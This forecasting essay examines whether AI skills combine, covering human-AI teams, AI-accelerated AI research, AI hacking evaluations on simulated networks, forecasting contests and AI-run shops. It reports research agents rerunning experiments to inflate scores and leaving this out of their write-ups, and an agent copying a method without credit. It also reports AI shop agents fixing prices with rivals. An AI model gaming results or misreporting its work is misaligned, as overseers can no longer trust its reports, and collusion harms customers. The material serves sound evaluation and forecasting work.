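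The missing comparison, the AI working alone, is easy to add. Programmers who will work without AI are getting hard to find, but once the AI is the stronger partner, the team's gain should be measured against what the AI does alone. That condition needs no human participants, so anyone running a trial of this sort could add it for the price of the computing.

### Diagnosis, with and without the doctor

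Diagnosis is one field where researchers have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The uplift was 2 points, small enough to be chance, and the team gain was minus 16. The doctors made little use of the AI's ability, so someone who saw only the first two scores would wrongly conclude that it was no use for diagnosis.

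Microsoft's October 2026 study tested AI against doctors rather than in teams with them, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside studies of human-AI teams. The system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, argue and order tests step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, and the Korean journalist 박 (2026) gives the details in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). On 304 very hard published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 22% of the time from memory and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

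The comparison is somewhat unfair to medicine because, as the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, a hospital would send its hardest cases to specialists or a team of them. The figures still give a rough upper limit on what general physicians could add. The AI missed 17% of the hard cases. If physicians with references solved 36% of those, the same share they solved overall, and always knew when to overrule the AI, they would add about 6 points. The same calculation gives about 9 points for emergency cases. Both estimates are probably too high, because cases the AI misses are probably harder than average for people too, and nobody always knows when to overrule it. Microsoft has begun a study on real patients with a Boston hospital, but it can measure team gain only if the researchers also record what the AI would have done by itself.

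### Can people tell where the AI fails?

Everything so far depends on whether people can find the AI's mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) starts from the consultants' experiment and explains why finding them might stay difficult even as AI improves.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. Between two neighbouring points it guesses, and its guesses get worse towards the middle of the gap. For a gap of length X, the average squared error is X/6. The user knows roughly how good the AI is overall but not where the gaps are.

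Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the dangerous spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the AI's points of knowledge are scattered completely at random, a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. An evaluator who gives every gap equal weight will therefore think the AI more reliable than its users do.

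Suppose using the AI is worth 1 minus the squared error, and doing without it is worth zero. The AI is then worth using on gaps shorter than 6 metres. Here is what the bridge is worth to two kinds of user, now and after the AI's knowledge becomes twice as dense:

| | Spans of 2 and 8 metres | Spans of 1 and 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| User who can't see the gaps and uses the AI for everything | −0.13 | +0.43 |
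| User who sees the gaps and avoids the long ones | +0.13 | +0.43 |

At first, the AI does more harm than good unless its users know where it fails. After the improvement, that knowledge no longer helps, because even the AI's worst answers are better than having no AI. The skill of working with AI could therefore be very valuable for a few years and then lose its value quite suddenly, although the AI is still just as uneven in relative terms.

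Gans also shows that learning from experience where an AI works is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once. A user who has found ten tasks the AI does well still knows little about whether it will do an eleventh well. This is consistent with the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed, and it suggests that a new model may replace the old one before people have learned where the old one fails.

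The model is not based on data, and it assumes that knowledge grows denser evenly, whereas developers can aim training at known gaps. Gans also considers a more direct way to give users the map, which is for the AI to show how uncertain it is about each answer. That may be harder than it sounds, because showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected. If AI gets better at recognising its own mistakes, users will get a better map, but the AI could then use the map itself and ask for a person's help only on the long spans.

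### A team gain of zero doesn't empty the office

A job may still need people even if studies reliably show that they add nothing to a task. In chess the task is the whole job, but in most work someone also chooses the task, supplies information the AI can't get, checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Sometimes the law requires a person to be involved whether or not they improve the answers.

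In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, to follow 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, asked for revisions more often and wrote more comments. So a firm could need more of a programmer's time after the AI wrote the code, even if the programmer added nothing while the AI was writing it. Hong's finding that no current model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee is consistent with this.

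The opposite can also happen, where people make an AI's decisions more accurate but the organisation would still do better without them. An AI might make 1,000 decisions an hour and get 80% right. A person raises this to 82% but can handle only 100 an hour. The AI alone gets 800 decisions right each hour, and the team gets 82. The two extra percentage points may be worth the delay in drug approval, but they probably aren't in a fast-moving cyberattack or a trading contest. A forecaster should therefore measure the team's gain under the time limits of the contest in question.

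It also makes sense to measure it separately for each step that people still do, starting with review. If AI reviewers working alone became as good as AI reviewers with a human colleague, firms like those in Chen and Stratton's study could stop waiting for people to read the code. Much of the extra productivity now held up at review would then soon reach their output, even if the AI had not become any better at coding.

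## Test for combination in AI research

Staff at AI companies write code, review it and wait for one another's work, as they would at any other software firm, but their product is better AI. A system that became superb at AI research could work on its own weaknesses, so many forecasters follow this field more closely than any other.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes AI research as a loop. A more capable model does more research work, which raises total research effort and produces a still more capable model. Progress keeps speeding up only if each trip round the loop is faster than the last. More work may not raise total effort if everyone is waiting for computers to run experiments, and more effort may not improve capability much if good ideas keep getting harder to find.

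### From choosing a question to judging the answer

People still choose most of the research questions. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents by research phase, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction. Counting words understates planning, since a decision to drop a project fits in one line. But OpenAI also reports that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

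Academic scientists seem to do something similar. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked what they might investigate, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

Experiment design is harder to assess because no program can grade it. The best evidence is still that METR's staff, whose work includes designing AI evaluations, found none of the models' designs useful.

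Coding is much further ahead. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's 50% time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude also succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

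But "coding" is too broad a skill for a forecast. In November OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers at the same company do both jobs, yet the agents' odds of success are about eleven times higher on the training-run checks.

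Agents are also good at keeping experiments running. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

The weakest results come from interpreting and judging. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. The task is a little like reviewing a research proposal because neither has an answer key. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their judgement is behind but improving.

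Models are also poor judges of their own work. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study of 135 papers by nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them, and no paper met all the criteria scientists had set. The study also showed that checking only the finished manuscript has limits, so a human judge may have to review the agents' intermediate work too, which takes much longer.

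### Tests of whole research projects

A system could be good at most of these steps and still fail when it has to do them in a row. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the most direct test so far, from Epoch AI. It asked agents to rediscover something as useful as a technique from a recent human paper they had not seen. The technique, called SDPO, trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The test worked like this:

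1. Each agent received a strong existing training method, 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and no internet access.
2. It had to think of a better method, write the code, run experiments, interpret them, and repeat until it succeeded or gave up.
3. Epoch AI compared the improvement with what SDPO achieves.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 got 2%, according to the longer report (Owen, 2026).

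When both agents then stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made their results look better than they were. If a useless method's scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 noted privately that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. People would have to check everything such an agent reported, so even a successful one would save less time than it seems to.

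Carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck for AI, as is coming up with one. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments.

The test is a bit harsher than it looks, because SDPO is an idea that worked and researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. We don't know how many human experts would find anything as good with 3,000 hours of computing and no internet. The result also covers only one technique. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other techniques, and a human comparison group would make the test much more informative.

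Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar result using a different method. They gave agents two unpublished research questions and asked the people who had worked on each question to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering needed to finish both projects, but the original researchers rejected both results because the research wasn't good enough. Two questions are a very small sample.

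### Anthropic's twofold speed-up

These tests suggest that AI can't yet do AI research by itself, but it could still be helping AI companies progress much faster. METR has tried to measure whether this is happening at Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

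The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

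METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most like to see. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

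In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic began training a larger kind of model called Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone didn't fit. A faster trend with no jump gives a similar forecast for next year, since the slope from now on is steeper in both cases. But if part of last year's gain came from a change that Anthropic can make only once, we shouldn't count that part as evidence that AI is improving AI.

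The assessment is still strong evidence against forecasts of almost no effect this year. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

### How much faster are the researchers?

To double a company's progress, AI has to do much more than double the speed of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

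Models improve because companies use more computing to train them, which adds c to the rate of progress, and because researchers find better methods, which adds m. If the total rate doubles while c stays the same, the contribution from methods has to rise to 2(c + m) − c, which is 2 + c/m times its old value. That is 2.5 times if methods used to provide two thirds of progress, and 3 times if they provided half.

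Researchers also need computing to test their methods. Suppose progress on methods depends equally on labour L and experimental computing K:

rate of progress on methods ∝ √(L × K)

With K unchanged, L has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up because it is uncertain how much of it comes from AI, so researchers would need to get 4 to 9 times as much done. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

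Both assumptions in the formula strongly affect the result. For example, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods requires a 6.25-fold labour gain with equal weights, 3.7-fold if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 21-fold if its weight is 0.3.

The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for less computing. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in the whole economy, even unlimited labour could speed up methods by only 35%. At 0.5, it could at most double the speed. If METR's estimate is right, computing has limited AI research much less than those figures would suggest. Davidson also thinks the result rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but points out that a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

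Is a tenfold gain in labour believable? Other measures give very different answers:

| What people measured | Times higher |
|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | More than 45 |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimate of their gain from AI | 12 |
| Labour gain that Cotra infers from METR's assessment | 4 to 10 |
| Survey respondents' estimate of their speed, early 2026 | 3 |
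| The same respondents' estimate of the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 |

The figure for the increase in code comes from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, which also put Claude's share of the company's code above 90% in September. This increase is the least useful figure here. When it was only eightfold, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

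METR (2026), which ran the survey, expects people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up to be higher than the change in the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to write twenty small tools may write them much faster but not have needed most of them. The survey doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, because not all the respondents were at Anthropic and stronger models have appeared since.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that even a fourfold productivity gain would require AI to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Redwood Research then considered this very unlikely. METR's assessment makes it considerably more plausible, but perhaps less so than Cotra's arithmetic suggests, because some recent progress may have come from methods that were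 unusually easy to improve.

### Are benchmark horizons forty times too long?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is much more sceptical about what AI can do inside these companies. It compares the length of task models can complete on benchmarks (their horizon) with the length they can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, when the benchmark figures are matched to each company's own models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If Naam instead uses the estimated 26.7-hour benchmark horizon of the most capable model on 1 September, the ratios are 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

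These numbers sound devastating, but the two sides don't measure quite the same thing.

Naam converts scores on the general capability index into benchmark horizons, and this seems to greatly overstate the horizons of the best models. METR's November tests gave the best public models a horizon of about 27 hours at 50% success. In earlier tests the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter, which would make it 4.5 to 7 hours for these models. OpenAI's ratio would then be between about 22 and 34, so the 33-fold gap is believable and the 133-fold one probably isn't.

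METR also gets its human times by timing people, while OpenAI's are estimates from an AI classifier. Outside contractors can need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if the classifier estimates times for OpenAI's own researchers, a task rated at 12 minutes might take METR's testers an hour or more. This could account for a large part of the gap.

Real requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Some are impossible, as Naam's critics have pointed out, and in others the researcher forgets to mention something essential. Suppose 15% of requests fail for such reasons. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others. On METR's curve, with a slope of β = 1, these failures would shorten the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

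OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about 12 times its 80% horizon. METR's usual slope would give a ratio of 4 to 6, and the 15% assumption gives about 11. At 50% success, the gap between METR's best public models and OpenAI's internal work is about elevenfold, which is large but only a third of Naam's figure.

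Ratios of horizons can also exaggerate differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons are both in the 2 to 30 minute range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

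Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is harder to dismiss, because a constant error in measuring task lengths would not affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But OpenAI says its researchers now give agents more complicated work. If they save the harder two-hour tasks for better agents, the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend.

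A forecaster should use the internal figures, despite their faults, to estimate how much real work a company can hand over to AI today. METR's horizon is better for tracking how quickly AI is improving at well-defined tasks.

### The bottleneck, and what a twofold speed-up proves

The most likely bottleneck in AI research is now judgment: noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, deciding whether a result is real, and choosing what to do next. In the six months to July, people at OpenAI stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Unless people check work much faster or agents need less checking, adding agents will only increase the amount of work waiting for review.

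This isn't the only bottleneck, since agents fail most of OpenAI's complex inference coding tasks and couldn't fully reproduce SDPO even when they knew about it. Computing power may also become scarcer as the other delays shrink. But companies can train models on code that a program can test, and they don't yet have a good way to train them to judge which experiments are worth running, so difficult engineering will probably stop being a bottleneck first.

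The size of Anthropic's speed-up can help show whether AI's separate skills have combined or people are only getting very fast help. Fast help alone could easily double researchers' pace. By Amdahl's law, AI would only have to remove half of their working time, and people could still choose questions and judge results as slowly as before. For a tenfold gain, people's remaining work would have to fit into a tenth of the time they used to spend on everything. That would mean either that choosing questions and judging results never took long, or that AI now helps a great deal with those too.

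The main question is how large the labour gain is. If it is twofold or threefold, AI is a very good assistant, but a tenfold gain would mean AI supplies much of the judgement it seemed to lack in the tests, at least when experts are there to correct it. That is possible, because the tests used older models than Anthropic has internally. But most of the direct evidence suggests that AI is mainly a fast assistant, because agents still do badly when nobody steps in.

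Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is the closest thing to a direct measure of combination. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. If this is right, the skills are starting to combine on some projects. However, the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and judging research is the AI skill we have most reason to doubt.

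Crossing the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy wouldn't show that AI can do research without people either, because a company could cross it with AI that only helps people work faster. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when capabilities improve at twice the fastest earlier rate and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

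An AI company could test whether agents can do its research without human direction by taking a sample of its real research projects and randomly choosing half for agents to finish alone, with the same computing power as the other half and a time limit. Researchers would steer the other half as usual, and reviewers who didn't know which were which would judge all the results. If the agents' results were nearly as good, the company's researchers would no longer limit the pace of its research, and it could speed up by buying more computers.

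## Test for combination in cyberattack, prediction and business

Nobody inside an AI company is trying to make its research agents fail, but in a contest an opponent usually is, and how that opponent responds matters a great deal. A passive opponent, like a locked building without guards, behaves the same way whatever the AI does, while an adaptive one notices what the AI is doing and adjusts. Most tests use passive opponents because they are cheaper and stay the same from one model to the next, but general strategic advantage means beating adaptive ones.

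Cyberattack, predicting world events and running a business all bear on general strategic advantage, but they differ in how soon an AI finds out whether it has done well. It often finds out within seconds when hacking and after weeks or months when forecasting, but it may never be clear whether a business decision was a good one.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

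Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test hacking skills separately. On the network it completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The product rule fits these results fairly well. If every step had the same independent chance of success, finishing all 32 steps three times in ten would require a 96.3% chance per step (0.3^(1/32)), and an average attempt would get through about 18 steps. The real average was a little higher, perhaps because the later steps were harder.

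By May, a newer version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Under the same assumption, that requires a 98.4% success rate per step, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the rate of finished attacks. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

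Yet by then Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest single-skill tasks, each rated at eight hours or more of expert work, on every try. It still failed four in ten attempts at a whole attack on a weakly defended network, so a forecaster who looked only at those six tasks would have wrongly thought that hacking was no longer useful as a test.

AISI expected its next network, Zero Energy, to last much longer. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In the earlier networks AISI had deliberately left a way in, but this time it left none. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest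 cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

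This is the clearest case so far of AI models combining skills without human help. The programmers of AlphaGo and Cicero had to decide how the parts of their systems would work together. The Astra models received a goal and worked out the rest, designing their own experiments and building or repairing tools. AISI had not seen models do that in its networks before. It also thinks the results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

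A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, so money would hardly limit a state that had the model and wanted to attack many targets at once.

### The conditions of the test

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions well, and several of them made the task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. The results therefore apply to OpenAI using its own model, or a thief using a stolen copy, rather than to an ordinary customer.

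A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. It plans separate tests of getting in and moving around. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching.

Other conditions could have helped or hurt the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

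GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of such a record, so Astra is clearly reliable on Zero Energy. But all the runs were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on twelve different ones.

Tests with many targets show a less sudden change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the hardest group. (GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even within hacking our idea of difficulty is a poor guide.)

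If a model's skill rises steadily, the model will beat different targets at different times. Each target seems to be beaten suddenly, although the share of targets the model can beat grows gradually. Forecasters should base their trend on that share and treat the defeat of a single famous target as one data point.

### When somebody is watching

Defenders make every clumsy action a risk. Suppose an attack involves n noticeable actions, and the defenders spot each one with probability d and then lock the attacker out. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

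(1 − d)ⁿ

With 300 noticeable actions, the chance of going undetected is 74% if the defenders spot one in a thousand, but only 5% if they spot one in a hundred. A model could have a perfect record on an unguarded network in either case. AISI's April test didn't penalise models for setting off alarms, so they had no reason to be careful. A model that knew somebody was watching might take far fewer noticeable actions, or it might need that many to succeed.

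Real attacks provide some evidence. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the main victims are organisations that neglect basic security.

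An organisation that neglects the basics is close to a passive opponent. The April test on a weakly defended network therefore seems to have been a reasonable guide to what happened to such organisations about half a year later, even though the real attackers mostly used cheaper models. A well-run bank has people who respond to attacks, so it would be rash to apply the same delay to Zero Energy and predict that such banks will start falling to attackers next summer.

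Defenders can use AI too, but David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. This is plausible, because a company that lets an AI change its network at any hour might shut down its own payroll, a risk attackers don't face. Having capable AI therefore doesn't guarantee power for defenders either, and the slowness of their organisations helps attackers.

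### Predicting world events

The latest comparison with expert forecasters is nearly a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems set up to research a question and give a probability. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

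100 × ln(p_bots / p_people)

where each p is the probability that team gave to what actually happened. If something happens that the bots thought 60% likely and the people 66%, the bots score −9.5. Zero means the teams did equally well.

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the real outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Over the summer they averaged −0.26, and Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, so the professionals' lead could easily be luck. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be some 6 points in either direction, which is still much smaller than the second-quarter gap.

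Extending a trend line can give the wrong forecast. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell further behind over the following year, so anyone who extended that trend would have predicted an even wider gap in 2026.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The quality of bots also varies widely, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. To forecast strategic advantage, a forecaster should look at the best bots, because a serious rival would use them.

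The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and uses a program to generate others from statistics such as share prices and conflict records. Its scoring starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. For example, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the organisers convert this to a scale where constant guesses of 50% score 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

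In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to this. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The Metaculus result deserves more weight because people and bots answered the same live questions.

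### From good forecasts to winning bets

Forecasting as well as an expert may not be enough to beat anybody. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. When Dominus (2026) checked in August, none of the 527 forecasters on the site had reliably done better than that price, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant could therefore get near the top of this part of the ranking by copying the price, which would earn nothing in a real market.

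A market is also an adaptive opponent, because a large bet moves the price and other traders learn from it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This alone is weak evidence, because founders don't usually publicize their losses. If it is true, though, it shows real skill against people with money at stake.

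This example also shows how such an advantage runs out. Repeating the 57,000-fold gain over another seven months would produce $114 billion. The market doesn't contain that much money, and other traders would have stopped taking the bets long before. If several firms have equally good forecasters, their bets will also move prices until none of them can profit.

Generals and chief executives most need to forecast how a rival would respond to each of several possible moves, and prediction tests leave this out. Only one of the moves is made, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. A rival who learns of a forecast can also respond differently.

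### Running a shop

The best-known business trials are small and date mostly from 2025. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and messaging with customers. The shop didn't make a profit, as AISI noted in its list of AI's limitations. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

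Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, simulated the same job in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and goods at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run finished at $476, less than it started with.

The failed runs usually began with a small mistake about the state of the business, such as misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. The model then tried to sell goods that hadn't arrived, went off on a tangent and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. The models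 lacked the habit of checking whether something had really happened, which a competent shopkeeper does without thinking of it as a skill.

Later models did much better in simulation. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, in a harder version where some suppliers try to overcharge. In a version with competing AI shops, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. This raised its profit in the simulation, but a real firm might have been taken to court for it. Some of the profit in such tests therefore depends on opponents and regulators not reacting as real ones would.

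In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a vending machine in its newsroom. The reporters soon talked it into cutting its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation and lost hundreds of dollars. By then the shop Claude ran in Anthropic's own office had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic's staff had played tricks on their shop too, but the reporters set out to break theirs.

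### Do clear goals and cheap retries explain the order?

| | Cyberattack | Prediction | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI learns it was wrong | Often within seconds | When the event happens or doesn't | At the end of the month, without learning which decision was to blame |
| Cost of another try | Very low if nobody is watching | No second try at the same question | Lost money and customers |
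| Best result | Every run on one hardened network | Level with professionals | Profit in simulation, losses with hostile customers |

Skills seem to combine sooner where an AI finds out quickly whether each separate step worked. Having a goal that is easy to check and a task that is easy to retry may not be enough to explain the order, because profit is also easy to check and Project Vend still lost money. When Claude gave someone a ruinous discount, the immediate feedback was positive because the customer was happy.

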